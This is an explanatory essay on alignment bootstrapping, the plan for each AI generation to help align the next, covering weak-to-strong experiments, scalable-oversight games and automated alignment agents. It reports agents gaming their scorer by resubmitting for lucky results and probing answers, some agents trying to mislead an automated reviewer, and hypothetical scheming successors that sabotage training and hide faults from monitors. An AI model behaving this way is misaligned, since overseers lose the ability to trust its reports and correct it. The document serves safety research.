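OpenAI turned Leike's idea into an official plan in July 2023, when it created a "Superalignment" team under Leike and OpenAI cofounder Ilya Sutskever. The team aimed to build an automated alignment researcher at roughly human level, which OpenAI would then run on vast amounts of computing power to align far more capable systems step by step. Before that, the team had to develop a training method for tasks that people find hard to evaluate, validate the resulting model, and test the whole process on deliberately misaligned models. OpenAI gave itself four years to solve the main technical problems and promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by then.

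The team lasted less than a year. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024 and that the company then disbanded the team, which had about 25 members left. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work said it never received anything close to 20%. Managers repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. One of these people said nobody had made clear whether the promise meant 20% in each of the four years or 5% a year. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions, but Leike said publicly that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power.

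OpenAI didn't really try the plan, so this history is little evidence of whether it would have worked. It does show that a company can adopt bootstrapping as its strategy and then fail to give it the necessary resources. Work on the idea continued after the team ended. Leike went on to work at Anthropic, where Wen, Qiu and colleagues built AI agents that study how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). In September 2026, OpenAI stated that it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. That system would work under human supervision on both deep learning and alignment, so it would help make AI more capable as well as safe.

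### Which research to automate first

Carlsmith's April 2025 essay adopts Leike's goal and proposes an order for the work. He sorts research by how people can check it. On some tasks, the researcher only has to improve a number, such as how accurately a model predicts text. In ordinary science, people can also test claims with experiments and mathematical proofs. He calls the rest conceptual, because people can evaluate it only by thinking and arguing about it. In alignment, this includes working out which dangers to prepare for and judging whether a plan for a much more capable system makes sense.

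He proposes starting with the alignment research that experiments or proofs can check. Developers have better evidence about whether an AI is doing this research well, and the same skills are useful in other sciences, so companies have commercial reasons to automate them. The automated researchers can then run huge numbers of experiments on ways to evaluate conceptual work.

Researchers could insert subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments and find people who fail to notice them. If those people catch the mistakes when they watch two AI systems debate the argument, debate is a useful aid for that sort of work. Researchers could also ask a model to forecast events that happened after its training data ended. Forecasting is conceptual research in Carlsmith's sense, but here the answers are already known.

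Carlsmith argues that people may be able to build an AI that does conceptual research without first doing a lot of it themselves, just as they don't need to do much physics to build an AI that can do physics. He is only cautiously optimistic that this holds for alignment, and he accepts that people would still have to combine the experimental results into an overall judgment of safety. His plan depends on whether methods that work on planted mistakes and old forecasts also work on questions nobody knows the answer to.

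Under Carlsmith's plan, developers could also keep control once they have a good automated researcher. People could let the research run and step in only when they found a problem, even if the AI were better at alignment research than any of them.

### When to hand over

Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, argues that developers should defer to AI systems that are only slightly more capable than the minimum needed for the work. Deferring means letting AIs do virtually all the work of building and aligning their successors, as well as managing other risks and making strategic decisions. Redwood Research suggests the level of top human experts as a reasonable target. Less capable systems are easier to oversee, less likely to be schemers, and less able to seize power if they are.

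Waiting for a smarter system would save a developer much time only if a lot of work remained. Suppose the remaining work would take people 20 months, and that people need three months of preparation before they can defer to any AI. A system 20 times as fast as people would finish one month after the handover, for a total of four months. One 500 times as fast would finish in little more than a day, for a total of just over three months, so it would save less than a month. If the remaining work would take people 20 years, however, the faster system would save almost a year. Redwood Research argues that, in that case, the slower system could itself decide to bring in a more capable one, after studying the risks for far longer than people could.

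The systems don't have to be perfect at the handover. Redwood Research hopes for a "Basin of Good Deference", a range of starting points from which each generation makes the next more aligned and wiser as well as more capable. It is fairly confident that something like this exists, but not sure how easy it would be to reach. Staying in the basin takes extra research effort, which Redwood Research calls a tax. The tax would be 50% if raising capability to a certain level took 100 units of effort and keeping the systems trustworthy at that level took another 50. It could be close to zero or well above 100%, and whoever does the extra work needs enough of a lead over competitors to have time for it. Redwood Research guesses that, given a good start, the AIs would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with a lead of about a month.

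That guess covers only part of the problem, because Redwood Research mostly assumes developers have already dealt with scheming. Redwood also expects a company in a hurry may hand over at a level of risk it would otherwise reject, because every alternative looks worse.

### How errors could accumulate

All of these proposals assume that trustworthiness carries over from one generation to the next. This can fail even when the earlier model is honest, since GPT-5 could do its best and still miss a flaw in GPT-6. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* warns of a cycle in which each misaligned system produces another that is more capable, and so potentially more harmful. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* says the first agent must be free of scheming, since it helps produce the evidence about its successors.

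Even a small chance of failure adds up over many generations. If each step succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, then $n$ steps in a row succeed with probability $p^n$. For 20 steps, this gives:

$$0.99^{20} \approx 0.82 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.95^{20} \approx 0.36.$$

For a 95% chance that all 20 steps succeed, each would have to succeed about 99.7% of the time. Nobody knows how to estimate a single step's reliability anywhere near that precisely.

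The calculation is misleading if the steps are not independent. Suppose the only risk is one that would make every step fail, such as the company's tests being unable to detect a certain form of scheming. If the chance of this is 5%, each step has a 95% chance of success, and so does the whole chain. But correlation is harmful when several systems check the same work. If ten reviewers each miss a flaw 10% of the time, independently, all ten will miss it about once in ten billion cases. Ten copies of GPT-5 could have the same blind spot, and then all ten would miss it 10% of the time.

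The calculation also treats every failure as permanent, although people or later systems might repair some. Suppose an aligned generation has a 5% chance of producing a misaligned successor, but a misaligned one has a 50% chance of producing an aligned successor, because someone notices the problem and fixes it. The probability that the twentieth generation is aligned is then about 91%, rather than 36%. Redwood Research's basin is an optimistic version of this, in which each generation corrects some of its predecessor's faults. Repair is plausible if the fault is an honest misunderstanding that the system is willing to help fix, but much less plausible if the system is scheming, because it then has a reason to hide the fault and pass it on. A single misaligned generation might also do irreversible damage before anyone could repair the fault.

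The same arithmetic complicates the case for gradual growth, because dividing a large capability gap into ten small steps creates ten chances to fail instead of one. If the large step has a 10% risk of failure and each small step has a 1% risk, the small steps all succeed about 90% of the time, which is no better than the large step. If each small step has only a 0.1% risk, they all succeed about 99% of the time. Smaller steps therefore lower the total risk only if each carries less than about a tenth of the large step's risk, or if developers use the pauses between steps to find and repair faults.

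## Experiments on weaker systems training and checking stronger ones

Researchers can have a small model supervise a larger one, with the small model standing in for the human overseer and the larger model for the advanced AI. Because the researchers know the correct answers, they can measure how much the small model's supervision misses. They need this indirect method because nobody can directly measure how much safer small steps in capability are than large ones for AI systems whose work people can't evaluate.

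### Training a strong model on a weak model's answers

The best-known experiment of this kind comes from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), a paper by OpenAI's superalignment team. The team used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computing power to train as the smallest. They first trained a small model on correct answers to a task, making it a useful but fallible supervisor. The supervisor then labeled new examples, and the team trained a large model, the student, on those labels, including the incorrect ones. They also trained another copy of the large model on correct answers to see how well the student could have done.

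They measured success by the *performance gap recovered* (PGR):

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's accuracy} - \text{supervisor's accuracy}}{\text{large model's accuracy with correct answers} - \text{supervisor's accuracy}}$$

Suppose the supervisor gets 60% of questions right, and the large model gets 80% when trained on correct answers. If the student gets 70%, its PGR is 50%. A student that copied all of its supervisor's mistakes would have a PGR of zero.

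A large model might outperform a weaker supervisor because it has already learned a great deal from reading text. The supervisor may only need to indicate which task to do, without teaching the model how to do it. Similarly, a fluent speaker could work out what a grammar quiz is testing from an answer key with some errors, and then do better than the key.

How well this worked depended heavily on the task:

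| Task | Gap recovered by simple training | With a larger student | With intermediate models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks | often above 50% for the largest students | recovery rises | small improvement |
| Chess puzzles | from near zero to above 40% | recovery falls | clear improvement |
| Reward modeling | usually about 10% | recovery rises or stays about the same | no improvement |

The language tasks were two-way choices about things like ethics, common sense and the sentiment of a text. When a model about as good as GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 on them, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap. Reward modeling, in which the student learns to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, had the worst results of the three kinds of task. It is also the closest to real alignment work, because developers use these predictions to score a chatbot during training.

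Burns and colleagues improved on simple training in some cases. One method rewards the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradict the supervisor's labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this method raised the typical recovery on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The method did slightly worse than simple training when the student was not much larger than the supervisor, and no method they tried worked on every task.

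When a student was much more capable than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it learned to reproduce its supervisor's errors. Stopping at the best moment would have raised recovery by about 5 percentage points in reward modeling and 15 on the language tasks. But finding that moment required comparing the student's answers with the correct ones, which no one would have for a system beyond human ability. More encouragingly, larger students copied fewer of their supervisor's errors than smaller ones did, even though the training rewarded copying.

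The experiment differs from the real problem in two ways that probably make its results too optimistic. First, an advanced AI will have been trained on enormous amounts of human writing, so it may find it easy to predict what a human supervisor would say and give that answer instead of the true one. The students in the experiment had no comparable training in imitating small models. Second, the students had been trained on many human-level answers to human-level questions, so they already had the knowledge the experiment tried to elicit. Knowledge that no person has might be harder to elicit.

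Later work found that even a successful student may have learned something narrower than its developers think. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models with 8 billion parameters (adjustable connection strengths) on labels from models with 1 to 2 billion. Each student trained on one collection of preferences and was then tested on others meant to measure the same quality, such as helpfulness or harmlessness. Students often beat their supervisors on the collection used for training but lost much of that advantage on the others. One student had a PGR of 1,537.5% on its own collection but was 0.39 points less accurate than its weak supervisor on another.

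A PGR above 100% means the student did better than the same model trained on correct answers. A figure this extreme mostly reflects a tiny gap between the supervisor and that model. For example, the student would produce it by beating the supervisor by 1.23 points when the gap is 0.08 points. PGR is therefore informative only when the supervisor is clearly worse than the model trained on correct answers.

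Le and colleagues reduced the transfer problem by penalizing training that moved the student's internal representations far from where they started, so that the student would keep what it learned in pretraining while adapting to the labels. Their method was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons, but it still left one student 2.61 points below its supervisor on an unfamiliar dataset. If GPT-5 trained GPT-6 on questions it could grade, developers would have the same worry about all other questions.

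Mathematical work has mostly explained these limits without removing them. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) bounds the student's error and concludes that the supervisor must generalize well and that training the student too much on the supervisor's labels does harm. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) analyzes training directly on the supervisor's labels and the common alternative of cleaning up the labels first. In its mathematical model, both methods leave a systematic error that more data would not remove. It also proves that a procedure without this error exists, but it does not give one that is practical for language models.

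### When the gap widens

Burns and colleagues also tested bootstrapping, in which the smallest model in a chain labeled examples for a slightly larger one, which then labeled examples for the next, with two intermediate models before the largest. On chess puzzles, this recovered more of the performance gap than a single large step did, especially for the largest students. The improvement was small on language tasks, and there was none in reward modeling.

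This makes sense because intermediate models should help where a wider gap between supervisor and student lowers the fraction of the gap recovered, as it did in chess. In reward modeling, students almost never recovered more than 20%, even across fairly small gaps, so keeping the steps small would not have fixed the problem. This is some evidence against the claim that slow growth is sufficient, although the supervisors worked alone, without the tests and debates that a real developer would add.

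Larger students recovered a larger fraction of the gap on the language tasks, but this doesn't show that wide gaps are harmless, because the shortfall can grow even if PGR stays the same. At a PGR of 50%, a 10-point gap leaves 5 points unrecovered, while a 30-point gap leaves 15.

In these tests the student had no reason to resist supervision. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied oversight as a contest between an overseer and an opponent trying to defeat it. Language models of different strengths played both parts in four games:

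- In Mafia, a party game, five villagers try to identify one hidden enemy among them.
- In Debate, a judge picks the right answer after two AIs have argued for opposite ones.
- In Backdoor Code, a reviewer checks a program for a hidden malicious function.
- In Wargames, a monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company, and a third model narrates events and decides whether it got out.

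The researchers rated each model separately as overseer and as opponent, using the Elo system. If the overseer's rating is $G$ and the opponent's is $H$, the overseer's chance of winning is:

$$P(\text{overseer wins}) = \frac{1}{1+10^{(H-G)/400}}$$

Equal ratings give each side a 50% chance, and an overseer rated 400 points lower wins about one game in 11. They then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, for which they used its score on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on people's preferences between models' answers. From the fitted curves they estimated how often oversight would succeed against an opponent 400 points ahead in general ability:

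| Game | Estimated success at a 400-point gap | Side that gains more from general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | 13.5% | overseer |
| Debate | 51.7% | overseer |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% | opponent |
| Wargames | 9.4% | overseer |

Debate looks much better than the others, but a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. The estimates already allow for intermediate overseers wherever those would help, and the estimates fall further as the opponent gets stronger.

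The results in the right-hand column are more encouraging. In Debate and Wargames, a more capable opponent did hardly any better than a less capable one, while a more capable overseer did better. Backdoor Code showed the opposite pattern, but mainly because weak models often failed to write a working program. Among working programs, those from stronger models were no more likely to escape notice. The results of the four games suggest that developers can influence how quickly oversight gets worse by choosing its form.

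### Oversight through intermediate steps

Engels and colleagues also used these ratings to calculate the chance that every step in a chain of overseers succeeds.

In the simplest version of their model, a point of general ability is worth one rating point to either side. Let $D$ be the total gap in general ability, $n$ the number of equal steps, and $a$ the overseer's rating advantage over an opponent of the same general ability. Then:

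$$P(\text{all steps succeed}) = \left(\frac{1}{1+10^{(D/n-a)/400}}\right)^n$$

Suppose both $D$ and $a$ are 600 points. A single step succeeds 50% of the time, because the overseer's advantage cancels the gap. Two steps raise the overall chance of success to about 72%, and three raise it to 75%. After that, more steps reduce it slightly. Even an equally capable opponent beats this overseer about 3% of the time, so when steps are very small, adding another creates more risk than it removes.

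If $a$ is zero, the two sides are evenly matched when their general ability is equal. One step then succeeds only 3% of the time, and two steps about 2%. Dividing the gap lowers the chance of success because even a tiny step would fail about half the time. Small steps help only if the overseer has an advantage, and a larger advantage lets a chain of overseers cross a wider gap. The usual argument for bootstrapping assumes that overseers can check a slightly more capable system, which already requires some such advantage.

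This result comes from a calculation, because Engels and colleagues ran only single contests. It assumes that the fitted lines continue, that the steps are independent, and that an overseen system becomes a trusted overseer whenever its own overseer wins. But catching a system misbehaving doesn't align it, so a real developer would have to fix the system and check it again before trusting it as an overseer.

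The success rates may not apply to current systems. The players included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which are now well behind the frontier, and the opponents misbehaved because the researchers told them to. The backdoors were often obvious to people, and role-playing an AI that escapes is much easier than actually escaping. Success will probably still depend on the overseer's initial advantage, even if the rates change.

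### AI agents as alignment researchers

A trusted system also has to improve the methods for training its successor. Several experiments in 2026 tested whether current AI can do this. In March, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) introduced an agent that reduces known safety failures in language models, such as political bias, with very little human help. The next month, Wen and colleagues had Claude agents work on the weak-to-strong problem.

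Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 looked for ways to train a 4-billion-parameter model using supervision from a half-billion-parameter model. The task was to predict which chatbot answers people prefer, similar to the reward modeling task on which Burns and colleagues had recovered only about 10% of the performance gap. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000 of computing.

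That figure is probably too high because the agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. Some kept retraining with different random starting points and picked the luckiest result, while others worked out correct answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. The researchers hadn't foreseen these tricks, and when they patched the setup, the agents found new ones.

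The best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems, so the agents had made a real discovery. Another method worked on mathematics but failed on coding. When the researchers tried a third promising method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training systems, accuracy rose by half a point, which could have been chance. They suspect they adapted the method badly, but the result is a reason to be cautious about discoveries made on small models.

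In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported a broader test in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later version has a more modest title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. The test targeted ten failures, including deception, agreeing with a user's false beliefs, inventing facts, seeking power, and exploiting a flawed measure of success. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read earlier research and then spent up to 48 hours inventing ways to retrain a small model. Each attempt had about 30 minutes on one chip.

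The rules made it hard to get a good score through shortcuts. The agents could not copy a stronger model's behavior into the small one or train on any benchmark's data. They had to improve on three to five benchmarks at once, and a separate check rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. The researchers then tested the methods on a benchmark that the agents had never seen.

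On all ten failures, the agents' top-ranked method beat the untrained model on the unseen benchmark. The methods the researchers selected for further tests also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. But when the agents optimized for only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over. A developer who wants general improvements from automated researchers may therefore need someone to build several good tests of each failure.

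For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety proposed methods for seven of the ten failures. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea, which the team implemented faithfully. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours of searching on average. On deception, according to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and perfect performance, while the researchers closed 20%.

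*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* does not treat its comparison of human volunteers and agents as a direct contest. The volunteers submitted one-shot ideas, while the agents saw their scores and tried again. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so luck inflates it. Staff at leading AI companies, given more time and resources, might have done better than the volunteers.

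The scoring also favored agents over human participants, because only agents could revise a method after seeing it fail. The score is a geometric mean, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve, so a method that closed 40% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would score zero. On three of the seven failures, no human idea that passed the capability check scored above zero.

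It seems fairer to conclude that agents can search very cheaply once people have decided what counts as success. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers received $150 an hour. Starting the agents from a human idea made no measurable difference in a comparison of 30 runs with one and 30 without. But all the agents had read the same human research beforehand, so this doesn't show that they could have managed without people's ideas.

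The team also looked for cheating and found it in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these cases, an agent resubmitted the same method, hoping for a luckier score. In eight, an agent tried to mislead the automated reviewer that had to approve its plan. None of these eight reached the top three, and no cheating attempt became a reported result. The count includes only the cheating that the monitor caught, though, and the researchers point out that their agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

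The closest experiment to GPT-5 helping to align GPT-6 comes from the same paper. Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which scores two points higher than Sonnet 5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (158 against 156). Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours and could create training data but not new training methods. Its best solution used only about 2,400 examples and reached an alignment score of 65% on an automated audit of all ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

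Not all of the 65% is due to Sonnet 5, since the early version had already had some alignment training. The score is also the best of more than 50 attempts on the same audit whose score Sonnet 5 was trying to raise. And the capability gap was only two points, or about seven weeks of progress if scores rise by 15 points a year, as in the earlier examples. The experiment supports the premise that a system can help align a slightly stronger one, but it gives little evidence about how large the gap can safely be.

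All ten failures already had public benchmarks, so this was the sort of research that Carlsmith proposes automating first. The experiment doesn't address the worry in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that research without clear tests could contain errors nobody notices. Even with good tests, progress may slow. The agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour, but some failures might appear only after an AI has worked on a task for days.

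### Alignment over repeated rounds

A fault could be too small to notice until several rounds have added to it. Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, found a case of this in two open-weight 14-billion-parameter models, Qwen3 and Phi-4.

In self-distillation, a model learns to answer as it would have answered with some extra information in front of it. The same model serves as teacher and student, but only the teacher sees the extra information. The updated student then becomes the teacher for the next round. If $\pi_n(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to request $x$ after $n$ rounds, and $f$ is the extra information, then each round shifts:

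$$\pi_n(y \mid x) \quad\text{toward}\quad \pi_n(y \mid x, f)$$

The researchers used 20 harmful requests, all of which the original models refused or answered safely. The extra information was a harmless remark, either "Excellent" or "I like Owls". Adding these remarks did not make the original models more willing to help, so one might expect the training to do nothing or to reinforce the refusals.

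Instead, the models gradually stopped refusing. The researchers tested them on 440 other unsafe requests. When the remark was "Excellent" and the models trained on answers the teacher wrote, compliance rose from 31% to 97% for Qwen3 and from 26% to 94% for Phi-4. When they trained on answers the student wrote, compliance reached only 47% to 57%. As a control, the researchers replaced the remark with an instruction not to help, and this did not make the models less safe. The models' performance in mathematics and in following instructions stayed intact, so a developer who tested only those abilities would have missed the change.

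Feedback that sounded more realistic also caused the drift. In one test, another model played a friendly user who praised Qwen3's refusals and never pressed it to comply. Compliance still rose from 31% to as much as 64%. Randomly chosen harmless requests did not cause the drift, but the researchers found particular ones that did. Among the Qwen3 models they tested, which ranged from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, the larger ones drifted further.

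The researchers chose the point in training at which the models did worst on a validation test, so these results show how bad the drift can get rather than its typical severity. Each round was one small update on a single request and answer, far less than the work between GPT-5 and GPT-6. The model did not become more capable from round to round, and no overseer checked its behavior to decide whether to continue. Still, a developer who tested the remark once on the original model would have had no warning of the effect of many rounds.

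The obvious remedy is to check the model between rounds. In *ReSI*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built such checks into a loop that makes a model more resistant to harmful requests. In each round, automated attackers look for requests that get past the model's safeguards. AI agents then test different ways of training on the successful attacks, first in small trials and then at full scale.

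An update becomes the next model only if it passes a fixed test. The update must be safer than the current model, follow instructions well enough, and not refuse too many harmless requests. If several updates pass, the loop takes the one with the largest safety gain. If none passes, it keeps the current model and stops.

The limits on lost abilities are measured against the original model. If every update must stay within one point of the original on a test, the total loss on that test can never exceed one point. Comparing each update only with the previous model would allow a loss of 20 points over 20 rounds, without any single round looking alarming. Safety has to improve each time, so the slow decline in refusals that Abdel Sadek and colleagues saw should fail the test, provided that the test measures it.

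Across four models, a type of attack that the loop had not trained on succeeded 86.01% of the time before the process and 31.45% afterwards. Among the leading commercial and open models that Zheng and colleagues tested, GPT-5.6-Luna had the lowest attack success rate, at 56.69%. The process produced a large improvement, but nearly a third of the attacks still worked.

The fixed test may not explain the whole difference between the two studies, because their training also differed. ReSI trains models on successful attacks to make them safer, while the other experiment trained them on their own answers with an irrelevant remark. A direct comparison would run the same training with and without the test. Zheng and colleagues also call their process recursive only in a limited sense, because the model changes from round to round but the search procedure and the evaluation, both designed by people,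 stay the same. In alignment bootstrapping, later systems would design more and more of the tests themselves.

### The untested case

None of these experiments includes a successor that is beyond human ability and has a reason to hide its aims. The student models in Burns and colleagues' experiments had nothing to gain from resisting their labels. The opponents in the oversight games resisted only because they were instructed to, and people could check afterwards who had won. With a scheming successor beyond human ability, developers could not calculate the performance gap recovered, because they would have no correct answers to compare against.

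## Why fast self-improvement could leave successors unaligned

There are four main reasons to expect bootstrapping to fail if AI improves itself quickly. Fast self-improvement could leave too little time to check each new system, and it could make that system too capable for its predecessor to check. AI might also speed up capability research more than alignment research, because capability is easier to measure. And one misaligned system could corrupt all its successors before anyone noticed. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, warns that full recursive self-improvement might make people more likely to lose control of AI.

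### Too little time to check a system

Suppose OpenAI's staff would need 26 weeks to check GPT-6 properly. AI could take over 22 weeks of that work, such as running tests and searching code for errors. People need the other four weeks to understand the results, argue about them and decide what to do. If AI does its part $k$ times as fast as people would, the check takes:

$$4+\frac{22}{k}\ \text{weeks}.$$

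An AI ten times as fast as people shortens the check to 6.2 weeks, and one a hundred times as fast shortens it to 4.2 weeks. No AI can shorten it to less than four weeks, because people's part of the check takes that long. If GPT-6 can build GPT-7 in three weeks, either people skip some of their part or GPT-7 is ready before they have finished checking GPT-6.

Ord expects recursive self-improvement to speed up the work that creates risks more than the work that reduces them. AI can do some of the technical safety research, but it can do much less to speed up deliberation inside a company or society's efforts to understand and respond to the technology.

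People might also stay in the process without really checking anything. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, compares them to a judge deciding on bail after an opaque program has labeled the defendant high-risk. If experienced judges tend to defer to a fairly simple program on a familiar question, people will find it much harder to overrule a superhuman AI that argues that an even more capable one is safe. Conitzer thinks human involvement matters because leading models have shown new kinds of safety failure in the last two years, and he is not sure anyone clearly anticipated them. Automated tests based on older failures might have missed the new ones.

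But staff can do some of the four weeks of human work before training ends. They can agree in advance on which results would stop the project, and they can study partly trained versions of GPT-6 while training continues. If training GPT-7 takes three months, four weeks of human work fit easily. The time argument is decisive only when the time between generations is shorter than the part of the check that people must do themselves. That could happen soon with changes to the software around a model, which may take minutes, but it is less likely with full training runs. The argument therefore supports a minimum time between generations rather than a low rate of growth.

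### How much AI labor goes to safety

The usual reply to the time argument is that AI will also speed up alignment research, but that depends on how companies divide their AI labor.

Suppose a company has 900 people working on capability and 100 on safety, and AI then adds the equivalent of 9,000 researchers. If the company assigns 10% of them to safety, both kinds of research grow tenfold. If it assigns only 2%, the safety staff grows from 100 to 280, while the capability staff grows from 900 to 9,720. Safety research would move almost three times as fast as before but still fall far behind capability research, which would move almost eleven times as fast.

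The share that safety needs does not necessarily rise with speed. Let $W$ be the safety work that one generation requires, $L$ the total amount of labor and $T$ the time between generations. Then:

$$\text{share needed for safety} = \frac{W}{L \times T}.$$

If each generation requires 2,000 researcher-years of safety work, a company with the equivalent of 10,000 researchers and six months between generations must devote 40% of its labor to safety. If AI doubles the labor and halves the time between generations, safety work still takes 40%. So in principle a company could go faster without devoting a larger share of its labor to safety, as long as AI is as useful for safety work as for the company's other work and later systems don't need much more safety work.

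Nobody knows what $W$ is. *Alignment bootstrapping is dangerous* objects that companies face a problem of unknown difficulty, don't expect to solve it themselves, and are relying on a technique that no one has ever used. *Why would AI companies use human-level AI to do alignment* says that 5% of a company's resources might be enough, but that it probably won't be, and that capability research will probably outpace alignment. These are guesses, but OpenAI's superalignment team never received close to the 20% of computing power it was promised, so even a modest share can be diverted to other uses.

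Computing power may limit safety research more than labor does. A million automated researchers can't test their ideas without chips, and the company wants the same chips to train its next model. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes that governments require companies to devote a minimum share of their computing power to safety, and adjust that minimum based on measurements of AI capabilities. Auditors with extensive access to the companies would check that they comply.

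Those auditors would have trouble because much research serves both purposes. A better way to train honest models might also make them more useful. AI Futures Project proposes that companies publish all the code and results from the safety share, with limited exceptions. A company could still use that share for capability research, but its rivals would get the benefit. This seems cleverer than asking auditors to classify every experiment. However, publication could spread useful capability research across the industry, and some safety work, such as a catalog of ways to break a model's safeguards, would have to be exempt.

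### Methods that fail on the next system

Even with plenty of labor and time, GPT-5 might be too far behind GPT-6 to know what to check. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *AGI Ruin* (2022), and his colleague Nate Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), offered a theory of why this would happen. They argued that capability generalizes further than alignment, meaning that a system's skills will keep working in situations very unlike its training, while its good behavior may not.

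They reason that experience corrects an AI's mistaken beliefs but not its mistaken goals. An AI that misjudges the strength of steel will see its bridges fall down wherever it builds them, so general skill at forming accurate beliefs is useful almost everywhere. But an AI with the wrong goal can understand the world perfectly and use that understanding to get what it wants.

Soares compares this with human evolution. Natural selection favored whatever helped people pass on their genes, and human desires once served that end fairly well. Human intelligence later proved able to solve problems that none of our ancestors had faced, such as getting to the moon. But people did not come to care about passing on as many genes as possible, and they invented contraception. By analogy, GPT-6 could behave well in every situation that GPT-5 and the staff can set up, then pursue something else in situations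 that only a system as capable as GPT-6 could create.

Safeguards could also fail across a large capability gap. Conitzer describes a story in Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which an AI's thoughts drift into something like a new language, changing in content as well as wording. Safeguards designed to detect dangerous thoughts no longer detect them.

A milder version of this is already happening. Developers watch for misbehavior by reading a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it answers. *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement* (Kumari, 2026) reports on an essay in which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that this method is becoming less useful. Newer models are better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing it down. OpenAI is trying to combine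 the method with monitoring of the network's internal activity. The decline has been gradual enough for researchers to notice and respond. If several generations of progress had arrived in one step, they might have kept trusting a method that no longer worked.

The best reply to Yudkowsky and Soares is that growth can be fast without large steps. If someone had examined early humans every few generations and adjusted what they wanted, evolution might have produced people who cared a great deal about their genes. Developers can check and adjust AI in a similar way, as long as successive generations are close enough in capability. Small steps would help much less if alignment tends to fail all at once, and when growth is fast, they also leave less time for each check.

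Ord expects recursive self-improvement to bring larger jumps in capability between releases, which would keep society from learning from the harm that moderately powerful systems do. A company could still build and study many intermediate versions internally, so the gap between each system and its overseer would be small even though the public would see a large jump. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is mainly a reason to avoid large gaps, which can occur even when average growth is slow.

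### Capability research is easier to measure

Developers can usually tell within days whether a change in training has made a model better at mathematics or cheaper to run, and over a longer period they can look at revenue. They have no comparable measure of whether a model would stay honest once people could no longer check it. Since AI agents do their best research when they have a score to raise, they might automate most capability research long before most alignment research.

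Mistakes are also easier to recover from in capability research than in alignment research. A company that loses some money on a failed capability experiment can try again, but researchers may not get a second attempt if an alignment method fails on a sufficiently powerful system.

Carlsmith replies that much alignment research can use experiments too, and that developers should automate this part first. The experiments in which Claude agents found ways to reduce ten kinds of misbehavior support this view, because the agents made real progress once people had supplied good tests.

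One critic doubts that experiments are enough and gives an example from neuroscience. One measurement of how long a neurotransmitter takes to be reabsorbed after its release gave about one millisecond, and another gave about ten. Repeating the experiments would confirm both figures, but the critic says one team had actually measured how long the chemical takes to clear the gap between two nerve cells. Someone has to ask whether an experiment measures what its designers think it does, and a score gives no reason to ask. Likewise, an alignment benchmark could measure only whether a model sounds honest, and agents could raise the score for months without making any model more honest.

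The critic also points out that if an AI reviewer says a paper isn't missing any important ideas, people can't check whether it's right, though they usually can if it says one is missing.

Carlsmith answers that capability research requires the same kind of judgment, so companies have strong commercial reasons to build AI that has it. The difficulty would put alignment at a disadvantage only if it affected alignment research more than capability research. He accepts that it does for questions that resemble philosophy or forecasting, where people have a poor record of telling good work from bad. The problem is therefore smaller than the original argument suggested, but it still includes judging whether a plan for a much more capable system makes sense at all.

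Whether fast growth makes this problem worse depends on why AI automates alignment research later than capability research. Suppose automating alignment research requires an AI that scores five points higher on a capability index than automating capability research does. At 15 points of growth a year, the delay lasts four months. At 150 points a year, it lasts 12 days. Either way, AI gains five points during the delay, so faster growth does no extra harm. But if the delay lasts a year because people need that long to agree on what good alignment research looks like, AI gains 15 points at the slower rate and 150 at the faster one.

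### Faults that every successor inherits

If a misaligned GPT-6 sabotages GPT-7's training so that GPT-7 shares its aims, GPT-7 has the same reason to sabotage GPT-8. Ord lists this among the dangers of recursive self-improvement.

The faster each generation builds the next, the further a fault spreads before people find it. If people take six months to discover a problem in GPT-6, it will have reached only GPT-7 if each generation also takes six months, but GPT-16 if each takes 18 days.

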